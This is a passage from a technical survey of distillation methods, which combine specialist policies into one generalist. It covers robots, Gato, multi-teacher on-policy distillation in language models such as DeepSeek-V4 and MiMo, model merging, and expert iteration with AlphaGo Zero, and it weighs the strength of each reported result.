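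$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \left(R_i - c\,\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_0} - k\,\ln \pi_i\right)\right]$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the task's reward. The term with *c* penalises a specialist for differing from the shared policy, and the term with *k* rewards it for varying its actions. The shared policy learns to predict all the specialists' actions, so it approaches their average. Behaviour that is useful in several tasks can then spread to the rest. In a small test with two rooms joined by a corridor and a different goal location for each task, the shared policy learned to keep going in the same direction along the corridor.

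The reward for variety matters when one task is much easier than the others. Without it, all the policies can converge on the solution to the easy task before the specialists for the harder tasks have received any reward.

In three-dimensional environments, Distral learned faster and reached higher scores than separate or joint training on eight maze tasks, and did best on four navigation tasks. On eight laser-tag tasks, which differ more, it clearly beat joint training but was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each task. These scores are for the specialists, which benefit from the shared policy but are still separate agents.

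Kickstarting does produce a single agent, and lets it outgrow its teachers. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a distillation term to the student's ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, H(\text{teacher}, \text{student})$$

*H* is the cross-entropy between the two policies on the student's own rollouts. The weight *λ* starts high and falls towards zero, so the student learns mainly from the teacher at first and from the reward later. The researchers tested this on 30 three-dimensional tasks, scoring each relative to human performance and capping each score at 100.

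| Agent | Average score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large student without a teacher | 51.9 |
| Large student, small teacher, *λ* fixed at 1 | 41.2 |
| Large student, small teacher, *λ* adjusted automatically | 56.9 |
| Large student, small teacher, *λ* falling to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Large student, a specialist teacher for each task, *λ* adjusted automatically | 73.8 |

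With *λ* fixed, the student stopped improving near its teacher's level and ended up worse than a student trained without a teacher. Using specialist teachers, the student reached a score of 50 in about a tenth of the frames it needed without them, not counting the frames used to train the specialists.

The student could also learn a task whose specialist had failed to learn it. In a laser-tag task with one opponent, rewards were so rare that the specialist learned nothing. The specialist for a version with three opponents did learn, and the student learned the skill from that specialist and used it in both versions. The automatic adjustment soon reduced the weight on the failed specialist to zero.

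### Gato

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) took the merging of specialists much further in *A Generalist Agent*. DeepMind's Gato is a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that can play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It trained on 604 tasks, made up of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images.

For the simulated control tasks, the demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents that were at or near the state of the art in their own environments. The researchers recorded some of each agent's attempts during training, and found it effective to keep only those that scored at least 80% of the level the agent eventually sustained. The control data totaled 63 million episodes and about 1.5 trillion tokens. Gato learned to predict the recorded actions, so this was off-policy distillation with hard targets.

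To train one network on such different data, the researchers turned everything except images into whole numbers and then treated it like text. A button press was already a whole number below 1,024. A continuous value, such as the torque on a robot's joint, took several steps:

1. Squeeze the value into the range from −1 to 1, if it is not already there, on a scale that keeps more detail near zero.
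2. Divide that range into 1,024 equal bins and find the bin that the value falls in.
3. Add 32,000 to the bin's number, because the lower numbers are used for text.

For example, a squeezed value of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Each time step consists of the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens. Gato produces the action one token at a time, and a program converts the tokens back into torques or button presses.

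Many tasks look alike at the start, so Gato also needs a cue for which one to perform. A quarter of its training sequences began with part of another episode by the same agent on the same task. In the control tests, the researchers normally gave Gato a successful demonstration as a prompt.

On a scale where a random policy scores zero, Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 tasks, about three-quarters of the control tasks. Half is a modest standard. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato passed 50% of the expert's score on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which involves moving simulated bodies, it passed 50% on 21 of 30 tasks and 80% on 18.

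Gato's broad training did help it learn some new tasks. All its robot training data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated ones, it succeeded in 60% of attempts on a real robot. A model trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5%. But pretraining gave no benefit on the Atari game Boxing, which the researchers had held out of the pretraining data. Gato distilled a fixed set of specialists once, so it is evidence about at most the distillation step of a loop such as IDA.

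### Robots that go back and forth between generalist and specialists

Other methods use the generalist to create its own specialists. *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* (2022) starts from the observation that a generalist's progress often stalls while it still fails on some versions of a task. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a generalist by reinforcement learning on all versions until its performance levels off.
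2. Pick the versions on which it does worst and divide them among several specialists, each of which starts as a copy of the generalist.
3. Train the specialists in parallel.
4. Record demonstrations from the specialists on their own versions and from the generalist on the rest.
5. Resume the generalist's reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for behaving like the demonstrations.

The specialists have the same origin as the generalist, which also helped transfer in the language-model experiments described above. As in kickstarting, the extra reward guides the generalist without limiting it to copying. The basic method assigns the hard versions to specialists at random, while *GSL-PCD* (2024) groups them by features of the objects' three-dimensional shapes.

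DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) used a similar cycle to add new tasks to a robot agent. People demonstrated a new task 100 to 1,000 times by remote control. The researchers fine-tuned the current generalist on these demonstrations, had the resulting specialist attempt the task to produce more data, and added that data to the training set for the next generalist. The full agent covered 253 tasks, 240 from its main training and 13 from fine-tuning, on two types of simulated robot and three types of real robot. Because the specialists learn by imitation, new skills come mainly from human demonstrations.

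Recent work uses reinforcement learning to go beyond the human demonstrations. The generalist is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. These models often handle most of a long task but fail at brief steps that need precision, such as fitting a peg into a hole. A small specialist can learn just that step by reinforcement learning and take over when the robot reaches it. But the robot then needs an extra controller for every difficult step, and the specialists' movements tend to be jerky.

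In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) distilled such specialists back into the main model with a method called REPAIR. The main model first learned each task from 50 or 100 human demonstrations. The specialists then trained for 30 attempts, the robot made 10 more attempts with their help, and the main model made another 10 alone. At every difficult moment in these last 20 attempts, REPAIR took eight possible movements from the specialist, and the specialist's critic, a network that estimates how likely each movement is to succeed, rated them. The main model learned from all eight, but a movement rated half a standard deviation above another got about 150 times as much weight.

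The table gives success rates over 30 trials per task on real robots. In HG-DAgger, the comparison method, a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and the model learns from the corrections.

| Task | Before | Specialists take over | HG-DAgger | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a stick on a plate | 30.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inserting a peg with one arm | 33.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
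| Inserting a peg with two arms | 0% | 100% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Bagging groceries | 13.3% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Clearing a table | 20.0% | 100% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Putting toys in a drawer | 0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |

The student matched the specialists' success rate without their help and moved more smoothly, with 30% to 67% lower average jerk, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes. However, thirty successes in thirty trials are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The results show that a general model can learn the specialists' skills for a given task, which is less than was attempted with Gato or RoboCat. They don't establish that one set of weights could perform all six tasks.

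It may also be possible to train a generalist without specialists. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a general robot model on many tasks at once. The model improved across its training tasks and on tasks it had not practised, and the gains grew with the number and variety of training tasks. Updating the model with a learned critic worked much better than fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts. Joint training had failed on ten Atari games in 2015, but those networks had no prior training, whereas this model had already learned from a large body of robot data and sometimes succeeded at the tasks before reinforcement learning began.

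### When a generalist matches its specialists

Reed and colleagues' results suggest that Gato fell short of its teachers partly because it had to learn so much else. A network of the same size that they trained only on Atari games beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, compared with 23 for Gato. The teachers had not reached human level in the other seven, so imitation reached it wherever the teachers had. Gato may have lacked capacity, since larger versions did better than smaller ones after the same amount of training, and the researchers had limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time. But the 51 games made up less than a tenth of Gato's training data, so it may just have trained on them too little.

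A small network can be enough when the tasks are similar. A network with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, was distilled from separate experts on all 50 Meta-World tasks and succeeded 96.6% of the time. These tasks have much more in common than Atari games do, and the network did not have to learn anything else.

The way a student learns from its teachers can affect its success even when capacity and variety are not the problem. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the two-arm peg task, using ten attempts in which the specialist had helped. A student that copied the recorded movements succeeded in 60% of trials and also copied the specialist's jitter. A student that learned from eight new suggestions at each difficult moment succeeded in 76.7% when the suggestions were weighted equally and 90% when they were given the critic's weights. Jiang and colleagues describe two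 earlier robot methods, RLDG (2024) and PLD (2025), as also training on recorded specialist actions, but this experiment did not test either method directly.

The last part of the gap closed when the student trained on its own attempts:

| Attempts used for distillation | Two-arm peg | Clearing a table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with the specialist | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| 20 with the specialist | 90.0% | 80.0% |
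| 50 with the specialist | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 with the specialist and 10 by the student | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so 90% and 100% differ by only three trials. The clearest comparison is therefore on the table-clearing task with 20 attempts in total, where replacing half of the specialist's attempts with the student's own reduced failures from six to zero, as the theory of compounding errors would predict.

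## Combining specialist language models

A language model used for mathematics, programming and conversation has to learn from several kinds of reward. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. In software engineering, the model edits code in a test environment and earns a reward if the result works. For open-ended writing, a grader scores the answer against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning in each domain improves the model there, but keeping all the improvements in one model is hard.

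### How training on one skill can weaken another

The simplest method is mixed reinforcement learning, which puts prompts from all the domains into a single run. As with the Atari games, progress in one domain can undo progress in another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Xiaomi, calls this a see-saw effect. Developers can instead train on the domains in sequence, but the later stages don't reward the model for keeping earlier skills.

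Even training on a single domain can change a model's performance in others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, trained instruction-following specialists from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. All three scored 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points lower in mathematics than the models they started from. The mathematics specialists, however, became slightly better at following instructions.

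Mixed training also has a practical drawback. Developers often have to change the settings of a reinforcement learning run and restart it, and restarting a mixed run means starting over in every domain.

### Separate specialists, then one student

The remedy that most leading laboratories adopted in 2026 has three stages. In Xiaomi's version, they are:

1. Fine-tune a base model on example answers from all the domains. The result is a shared checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the model's parameters.
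2. Make a copy of the checkpoint for each domain and train it by reinforcement learning on that domain alone, with whatever reward and settings suit it.
3. Take another copy of the checkpoint as the student. The student answers prompts from all the domains, the specialist for each prompt's domain scores every token of the answer, and training reduces the reverse KL between the two.

The third stage is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). It uses the same loss as on-policy distillation from one teacher, but the teacher depends on the prompt. Separate teams can develop the specialists in parallel, and a failed run delays only one specialist. Xiaomi runs each specialist as a separate service that scores finished answers while the student is still writing others, so scoring adds almost no time to training.

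The domains still share the student's parameters in the third stage, so they can interfere with one another. But each specialist is now fixed and guides the student at every token. In Xiaomi's experiments, the student came close to its teachers after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The student's figures exclude the specialists' own training, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 samples per domain. Merging the specialists therefore takes relatively few samples, but the method does not reduce the total amount of training.

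### DeepSeek-V4 and its variants

DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models as teachers for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each specialist started from the pre-trained base model, learned from examples in its own domain and then trained by reinforcement learning. The finished models offer three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for these levels, using different length penalties to vary how long they reason.

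The student's loss is a weighted sum of reverse KL terms, one for each expert:

$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q_i)$$

Here *π* is the student's policy, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the policy of expert *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight that usually reflects the expert's importance. If every term applied to every prompt and the weights added up to 1, the loss would be lowest at a geometric average of all the experts:

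$$\pi(a) \propto \prod_i q_i(a)^{w_i}$$

For example, suppose a mathematics expert assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two possible next tokens, and a coding expert assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the student's target would be 0.6 and 0.4, which matches neither expert. DeepSeek avoids this by having the student follow the mathematics expert on mathematics tasks and the coding expert on programming tasks. The weights then determine how much each domain counts in training.

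DeepSeek uses the full-vocabulary version of this loss because it found the sampled-token version noisy and often unstable. To save memory, the training system stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer, which is much smaller than the full set of probabilities, and recomputes the probabilities as needed. It also groups the training samples by teacher, which reduces the memory needed for this step.

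The preceding model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also used specialists. Ma and colleagues cite it as an example of off-policy merging, in which the student trains on answers that the specialists have written. V3.2's training included a mixed reinforcement learning stage, which DeepSeek replaced entirely with on-policy distillation in V4. DeepSeek says on-policy distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with merging the specialists' parameters.

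Other developers use variations of this method. The name MOPD comes from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Its teachers covered mathematics, coding, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. Ma and colleagues report that the student matched or beat the relevant teacher on five of seven benchmarks. The largest shortfall was 2.2 points, on an instruction-following test where the student still gained 11.3 points.

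According to Hugging Face, GLM-5's developers train the model in successive reinforcement learning stages, then distill from an earlier checkpoint to restore skills that have faded. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is distilled from more than ten specialists, and from an earlier checkpoint of the student in areas that no specialist covers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nine teachers, divided by both domain and reasoning effort.

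### Xiaomi's controlled comparison

Ma and colleagues compared ways of combining skills in Qwen3-30B-A3B, always starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. They tested mathematics on the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, instruction following on two benchmarks, and software engineering on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems.

Some domains leave more room for improvement than others, so the researchers put them on a common scale:

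$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{merged model} - \text{starting student}}{\text{specialist} - \text{starting student}}$$

A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting student, and 1 means matching the specialist. In software engineering, the starting student solved 35.8% of the problems, the specialist 51.2% and the MOPD student 50.4%. MOPD therefore closed 14.6 points of the 15.4-point gap, which gives a score of 0.95. The overall score is the average of the scores in the three domains.

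| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Off-policy fine-tuning | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

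Task arithmetic merges models without further training. It subtracts the shared checkpoint's parameters from each specialist's to find what its training changed, then adds all the changes, usually scaled, to the checkpoint.

The MOPD student scored lower than its specialists on four of the five benchmarks. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where it scored 51.5% to the specialist's 54.8%. On AIME 2026 it beat the specialist by 1.7 points. These differences are small for competitions with only 30 problems each, though the researchers averaged scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

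The other methods had more uneven results. Off-policy fine-tuning slightly surpassed the specialist at following instructions but did badly in software engineering, where a task can take up to 50 rounds of interaction. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. Sequential training covered instruction following first, then mathematics and then software engineering. Mathematics performance declined during the last stage, but instruction following kept nearly all its gains, so later training doesn't always erode earlier skills.

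MOPD's advantage over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain than it appears from the overall scores. The two methods nearly tied in mathematics, and more than half of MOPD's lead comes from software engineering. MOPD scored 50.4% there and mixed reinforcement learning scored 48.8%, a difference of about eight problems out of 500, with one attempt at each. The experiment gives good evidence that MOPD can merge specialists with little loss, but weaker evidence that the resulting model is better than one trained with well-run mixed reinforcement learning.

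### Keeping teacher and student close

The specialists in this experiment all came from the student's own starting checkpoint. To test whether that mattered, Ma and colleagues replaced only the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. It belongs to the same family as the student but came from a different starting model. They tried both the sampled-token loss and a top-*k* loss, which compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens.

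| Mathematics teacher | Loss | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Overall normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-origin specialist | Sampled token | 51.5% | 65.3% | 0.937 |
| Same-origin specialist | Top-*k* | 51.8% | 64.8% | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sampled token | 45.6% | 51.6% | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Top-*k* | 0.9% | 0.4% | −1.190 |

With the larger teacher and the sampled-token loss, the student ended up slightly worse at mathematics than when it started. The other two domains stayed close to their specialists' level, so the whole drop to 0.600 came from mathematics. With the top-*k* loss, training broke down after about 18 steps and the student lost almost all its mathematical ability. The overall score fell to −1.19 because the mathematics specialist had gained only about nine points, so a loss of 49 points gives a score below −5 in that domain.

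The initial reverse KL per token was about 0.19 with the larger teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. A teacher that differs so much from the student gives low probabilities to much of what the student writes, so its feedback is mostly negative. This discourages the student's usual steps without showing it better ones. The student's answers also became less varied under the sampled-token loss.

Larger teachers can still work. Qwen's developers used them successfully after off-policy training, which may have brought the students close enough to the teachers to benefit. Even teachers that started from the same model as the student can be too far from it if their own training changed them a lot.

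In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of teacher from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, one with demonstrations and the other with reinforcement learning. On tasks that involve operating a phone, the starting model succeeded 17.7% of the time. The demonstration-trained and reinforcement-trained teachers were almost equally good, at 22.8% and 23.4%, but the former's student reached 19.9% and the latter's 24.2%. Each model made 351 attempts, so the students differed by 15 successes. In all three domains tested, the reinforcement-trained teachers' parameters had moved less from the starting model, and their students did better.

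Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested specialists that had drifted further. They worked with an internal model at the Chinese company Kuaishou and six specialists, each of which had gone through large-scale fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. Plain MOPD recovered only 30.0% of the specialists' average gain. The researchers raised this to 97.0% with a more elaborate recipe:

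- They started the student from an average of the original checkpoint and all the specialists, which brought it closer to every teacher.
- They chose training prompts that a specialist could solve and the original student could not.
- They gave every teacher equal weight, however long the answers in its domain were.
- They used a frozen copy of the student's starting point as an extra teacher, to preserve what it already knew.
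- They finished with a short round of training aimed at the domain that still lagged.

Before the final round, recovery was 91.3%. Starting from the original checkpoint instead of the average lowered it to 71.4%, and removing the extra teacher lowered it to 60.8%. The specialists had gained only 3.6 points on average, so these percentages make small differences look large. Moving from the best earlier method, at 79.8%, to the full recipe added about 0.6 points. Most of the benchmarks were also internal to the company. But plain MOPD left the student 3.6 points worse than before at business tasks that require tools, so a shared origin does not guarantee a successful merger.

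### A second round of specialists

The improved student can be the starting point for new specialists, as in the robot methods described earlier. Ma and colleagues tried one more round on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the first MOPD student, then distilled them back into it. They did no further training in software engineering.

| Model | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Overall |
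|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after round 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Specialists in round 2 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.030 |
| Student after round 2 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.986 |

A score of 1 still means the level of the first specialists. The second specialists surpassed that level, and the student gained about half of their improvement. It roughly matched the first mathematics specialist and outperformed the first instruction-following specialist. Its overall score stayed below 1 mainly because of software engineering, the domain without new training.

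The result shows that the merged model could still improve. It doesn't show whether the cycle itself helped, because the second specialists had also had more reinforcement learning in total, and training the first specialists for longer might have produced a similar gain. A single extra round also can't show how long the improvement would continue.

### How much each teacher counts

Even when each prompt goes to the right specialist, some specialists can still have too much or too little influence on the student. Li, Jiang and colleagues merged mathematics, coding and instruction-following specialists into Qwen3.5 students of three sizes. With plain MOPD, none of the students improved at mathematics, and none had a higher average score than the best student taught by a single specialist.

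The researchers traced the problem to the size of the student's per-token rewards. The instruction-following rewards were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as those in the whole batch, while the mathematics rewards were about half as spread out. Larger rewards cause larger updates. At the start of training, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient for the 4-billion-parameter student.

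Their method, Domain-Normalized MOPD, measures the standard deviation of the rewards in each domain, *σ<sub>d</sub>*, and in the whole batch, *σ*<sub>all</sub>. It then multiplies the rewards in domain *d* by

$$w_d = \frac{\sigma_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_d}$$

with limits of 0.25 and 4. If a domain's rewards are twice as spread out as the batch's, the method halves them. Instruction following was usually at the lower limit, so its influence fell to a quarter.

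| Student size | Average score before training | Plain MOPD | Domain-Normalized MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| 4 billion | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| 2 billion | 24.0 | 26.6 | 29.0 |

The 4-billion-parameter student's mathematics score rose from 50.2 with plain MOPD to 54.0, close to the specialist's 54.2. Reducing the weight of instruction following alone produced about 80% of the overall improvement at this size, while doubling the weight of mathematics produced about half. The main problem was therefore that the instruction-following teacher's feedback was outweighing the other teachers' feedback.

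In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite imbalance. They merged specialists in the same three domains into SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and instruction following suffered most. It accounted for 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the training tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in mathematics and coding.

The two groups average the loss differently, which explains part of the contrast. Gao and colleagues count every token equally, so an answer of 10,500 tokens has about 26 times the weight of one with 409. Li, Jiang and colleagues first average over the tokens within each answer, so both answers have the same weight and each token in the short answer counts about 26 times as much as one in the long answer. The specialists' own training must also matter, because instruction following still supplied 88% of the gradient when Li,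 Jiang and colleagues recalculated it by counting every token equally. Xiaomi also averages within answers and had no comparable imbalance.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the three specialist teachers conflicted. They compared the probabilities that the teachers assigned to the same tokens, and found that the highest was more than 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of them. Training without the tokens on which the teachers differed most made the student slightly worse. In this experiment, then, the teachers were compatible, and the problem was how much training each domain received.

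Their solution gives each domain an equal share of the training signal regardless of answer length, then shifts weight towards the domains where the student is furthest from its teacher. It also recalculates the rewards when the student trains several times on the same batch, since they depend on the student's current probabilities. The full method recovered 83.4% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 49.3% for mixed reinforcement learning and 35.6% for plain MOPD.

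One group had to reduce the influence of instruction following and the other had to increase it, so no fixed set of weights is likely to suit every merger. Developers need to measure each domain's influence in their own training run.

### Choosing a teacher without domain labels

Standard MOPD relies on a label for each prompt. But a user may ask for a calculation, a program to check it and an answer in a particular format, all in one message. Large collections of chat data often have no reliable labels.

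The simplest alternative is to average all the specialists' predictions, which produces the kind of blurred target described earlier. *MOPD-Router* (2026) instead describes a method that sets the specialists' weights separately at each token. An early version gave more weight to the most confident specialist, but this worked poorly because the mathematics specialist was consistently the most confident, whether or not its predictions were useful.

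The most successful version, ExpertAlign, uses two comparisons for each teacher:

- how the teacher's token probabilities differ from those of the base model it came from, which shows what it learned as a specialist
- how they differ from the student's, which shows how it would correct the student now

The method compares the directions of the two differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones, and negative for opposed ones. If the directions are similar, the correction probably reflects the teacher's special skill, so the teacher gets a high weight at that token. It gets no weight if the directions are opposite.

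The researchers tested it on a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters and three specialists of the same size. One training set had no labels, so they used another language model to label it for the standard method.

| Way of choosing teachers | Average score, unlabelled prompts | Average score, labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of all teachers | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| One teacher per prompt, chosen by label | 48.8 | 50.6 |
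| ExpertAlign | 53.8 | 54.6 |

The ExpertAlign student did better overall than its specialist teachers, which averaged 52.1 in their own domains, but it scored below the instruction-following specialist. Even on labelled prompts, more than half of the weight went to teachers from other domains. When the researchers used only the labelled domain's teacher, the average fell from 54.6 to 51.8. A coding specialist may therefore help teach part of a mathematics answer. Training with ExpertAlign took about 18% more resources per token.

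Other attempts at flexible routing have been less successful. Li, Jiang and colleagues chose a teacher based on the student's answer, but the average score changed by less than 0.3 points at all three model sizes. Their method used one teacher for the whole answer, and *MOPD-Router* also found that fixing the weights for a whole answer removed much of the benefit.

### Merging without training

Distillation may be unnecessary for combining specialists that have changed little from their shared checkpoint. The table shows how much of the specialists' average gain each approach recovered in four experiments. The first row uses Xiaomi's average of domain scores, while the others compare average gains across domains.

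| Student | Plain MOPD | Task arithmetic | Improved MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Xiaomi) | 94% | 86% | Not tested |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 41% | 86% | 75% |
| Kuaishou's internal model | 30% | 37% | 97% |

Task arithmetic beat plain MOPD in three of the four cases, and beat the improved version in one of them. Off-policy fine-tuning did even better on the Qwen3.5 students, surpassing the specialists' average at all three sizes. Xiaomi's ranking of the methods therefore does not always hold. Li, Jiang and colleagues caution that their methods used different amounts of data and computation, but the results show that simple methods can be hard to beat when the specialists are close to their starting point. The simple methods did badly on Kuaishou's model, whose specialists had drifted from theirs.

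One weakness of task arithmetic is that it applies every specialist's changes to every input. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, propose a more selective method. A neural network is largely made up of layers that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*. For each such layer, the method finds the weights that come closest to reproducing what every specialist's layer does with that specialist's own inputs:

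$$\min_W \sum_d \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\,\|Wx - W_d x\|^2$$

Here *W<sub>d</sub>* is specialist *d*'s version of the layer, and the average is over the inputs the layer receives while the specialist reads its own answers. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training. Suppose a layer takes two numbers, and mathematics answers use only the first and code only the second. The solution then takes the weights for the first number from the mathematics specialist and those for the second from the coding specialist, and reproduces the layer's outputs in both specialists exactly. If the two specialists' inputs are statistically identical, the solution is the average of their weights.

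The researchers merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both based on the open model Olmo 3 7B, using 256 problems from each domain to collect the inputs. The merged model averaged 61.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the coding specialist. The base model averaged 31.6%, and using the right specialist for each benchmark would give 62.8%, so the merged model kept about 94% of that gain. The calculation took a few GPU-hours per specialist.

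Some of the mathematics specialist's answers fell into repetitive loops and ran to the length limit. These answers were few but made up a large share of the tokens, so much of what the method reproduced was the specialist's behaviour on meaningless text. The method did no better than task arithmetic on AIME 2025 until the researchers removed the looping answers.

This test involved only two specialists, both produced by reinforcement learning that had barely changed the weights. For specialists whose weights have changed more, merging may be more useful as preparation for distillation. On Kuaishou's model, the simple average of the original checkpoint and the specialists recovered only 24% of the specialists' gain. But when Liang and colleagues used that average as the student's starting point, distillation recovered about 20 percentage points more of the gain.

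## Compressing search into a policy that needs no search

When the teacher is a search guided by the student's own policy, the policy in effect teaches itself. The search calls the policy many times to find better moves, and training then adjusts the policy to predict those moves without searching.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this method expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each round goes as follows:

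1. The current network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. A tree search looks for the best move in each position, using the network as a guide.
3. The network trains to predict the search's choices.
4. The search switches to the improved network, and the next round begins.

The positions come from the student's own play and the search labels them, so the method is close to DAgger with a search as the teacher. DAgger's teacher is fixed, but here a better network also improves the search, which gives the student something new to learn. The final program, which still searched during play, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program.

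### How AlphaGo Zero trains

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero applied the same idea to Go in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that outputs a policy *π* and a value *v* for each board position. The value is a prediction of the winner, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of continuations one position at a time. For each move *a*, it keeps the number of visits *N*(*a*) and the average value *Q*(*a*) of the positions that the move has led to. Each simulation walks down the tree, at every position taking the move with the highest

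$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

The search therefore tends to choose moves that have turned out well so far, and moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the path.

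Training starts from random parameters and repeats this cycle:

1. The program plays games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position, it stores the share of visits that each move received, *q*(*a*).
3. When the game ends, it also stores the result *z* for each position, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
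4. The network trains to predict both *q* and *z*, and the new version plays the next games.

The loss for one position is

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\,\ln \pi(a) + k\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared error trains the value. The sum is the usual cross-entropy for soft targets, with the search as teacher, so reducing it reduces the forward KL. The last term penalizes large parameters *θ*.

The rules of Go determine a winner in every game, even if both sides play at random, so the results always give the training cycle some information that did not come from the network's own predictions. A commenter made this point under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post in which Christiano compares the program's search with his proposal for amplification.

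After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours of training. A network that imitates its own search can keep improving as long as the search finds better moves, whereas imitating people limits it to about their level.

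### One update, and where the updates stop

Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and a search of 100 simulations visits them 60, 30 and 10 times.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Visits | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Training target | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Target minus policy | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The cross-entropy for this position is 1.09, and its minimum is 0.90, the entropy of the target. Gradient descent changes each move's raw score in proportion to the last row of the table. If the three scores could move independently, a step of size 1 would change the policy to about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, and further steps would bring it to the target. In a real network, all positions share the same parameters, so each update is a compromise among many positions.

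Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit shares represent. They approximate the distribution that gets the highest average search value, minus a penalty for departing from the current policy. That distribution is

$$q(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

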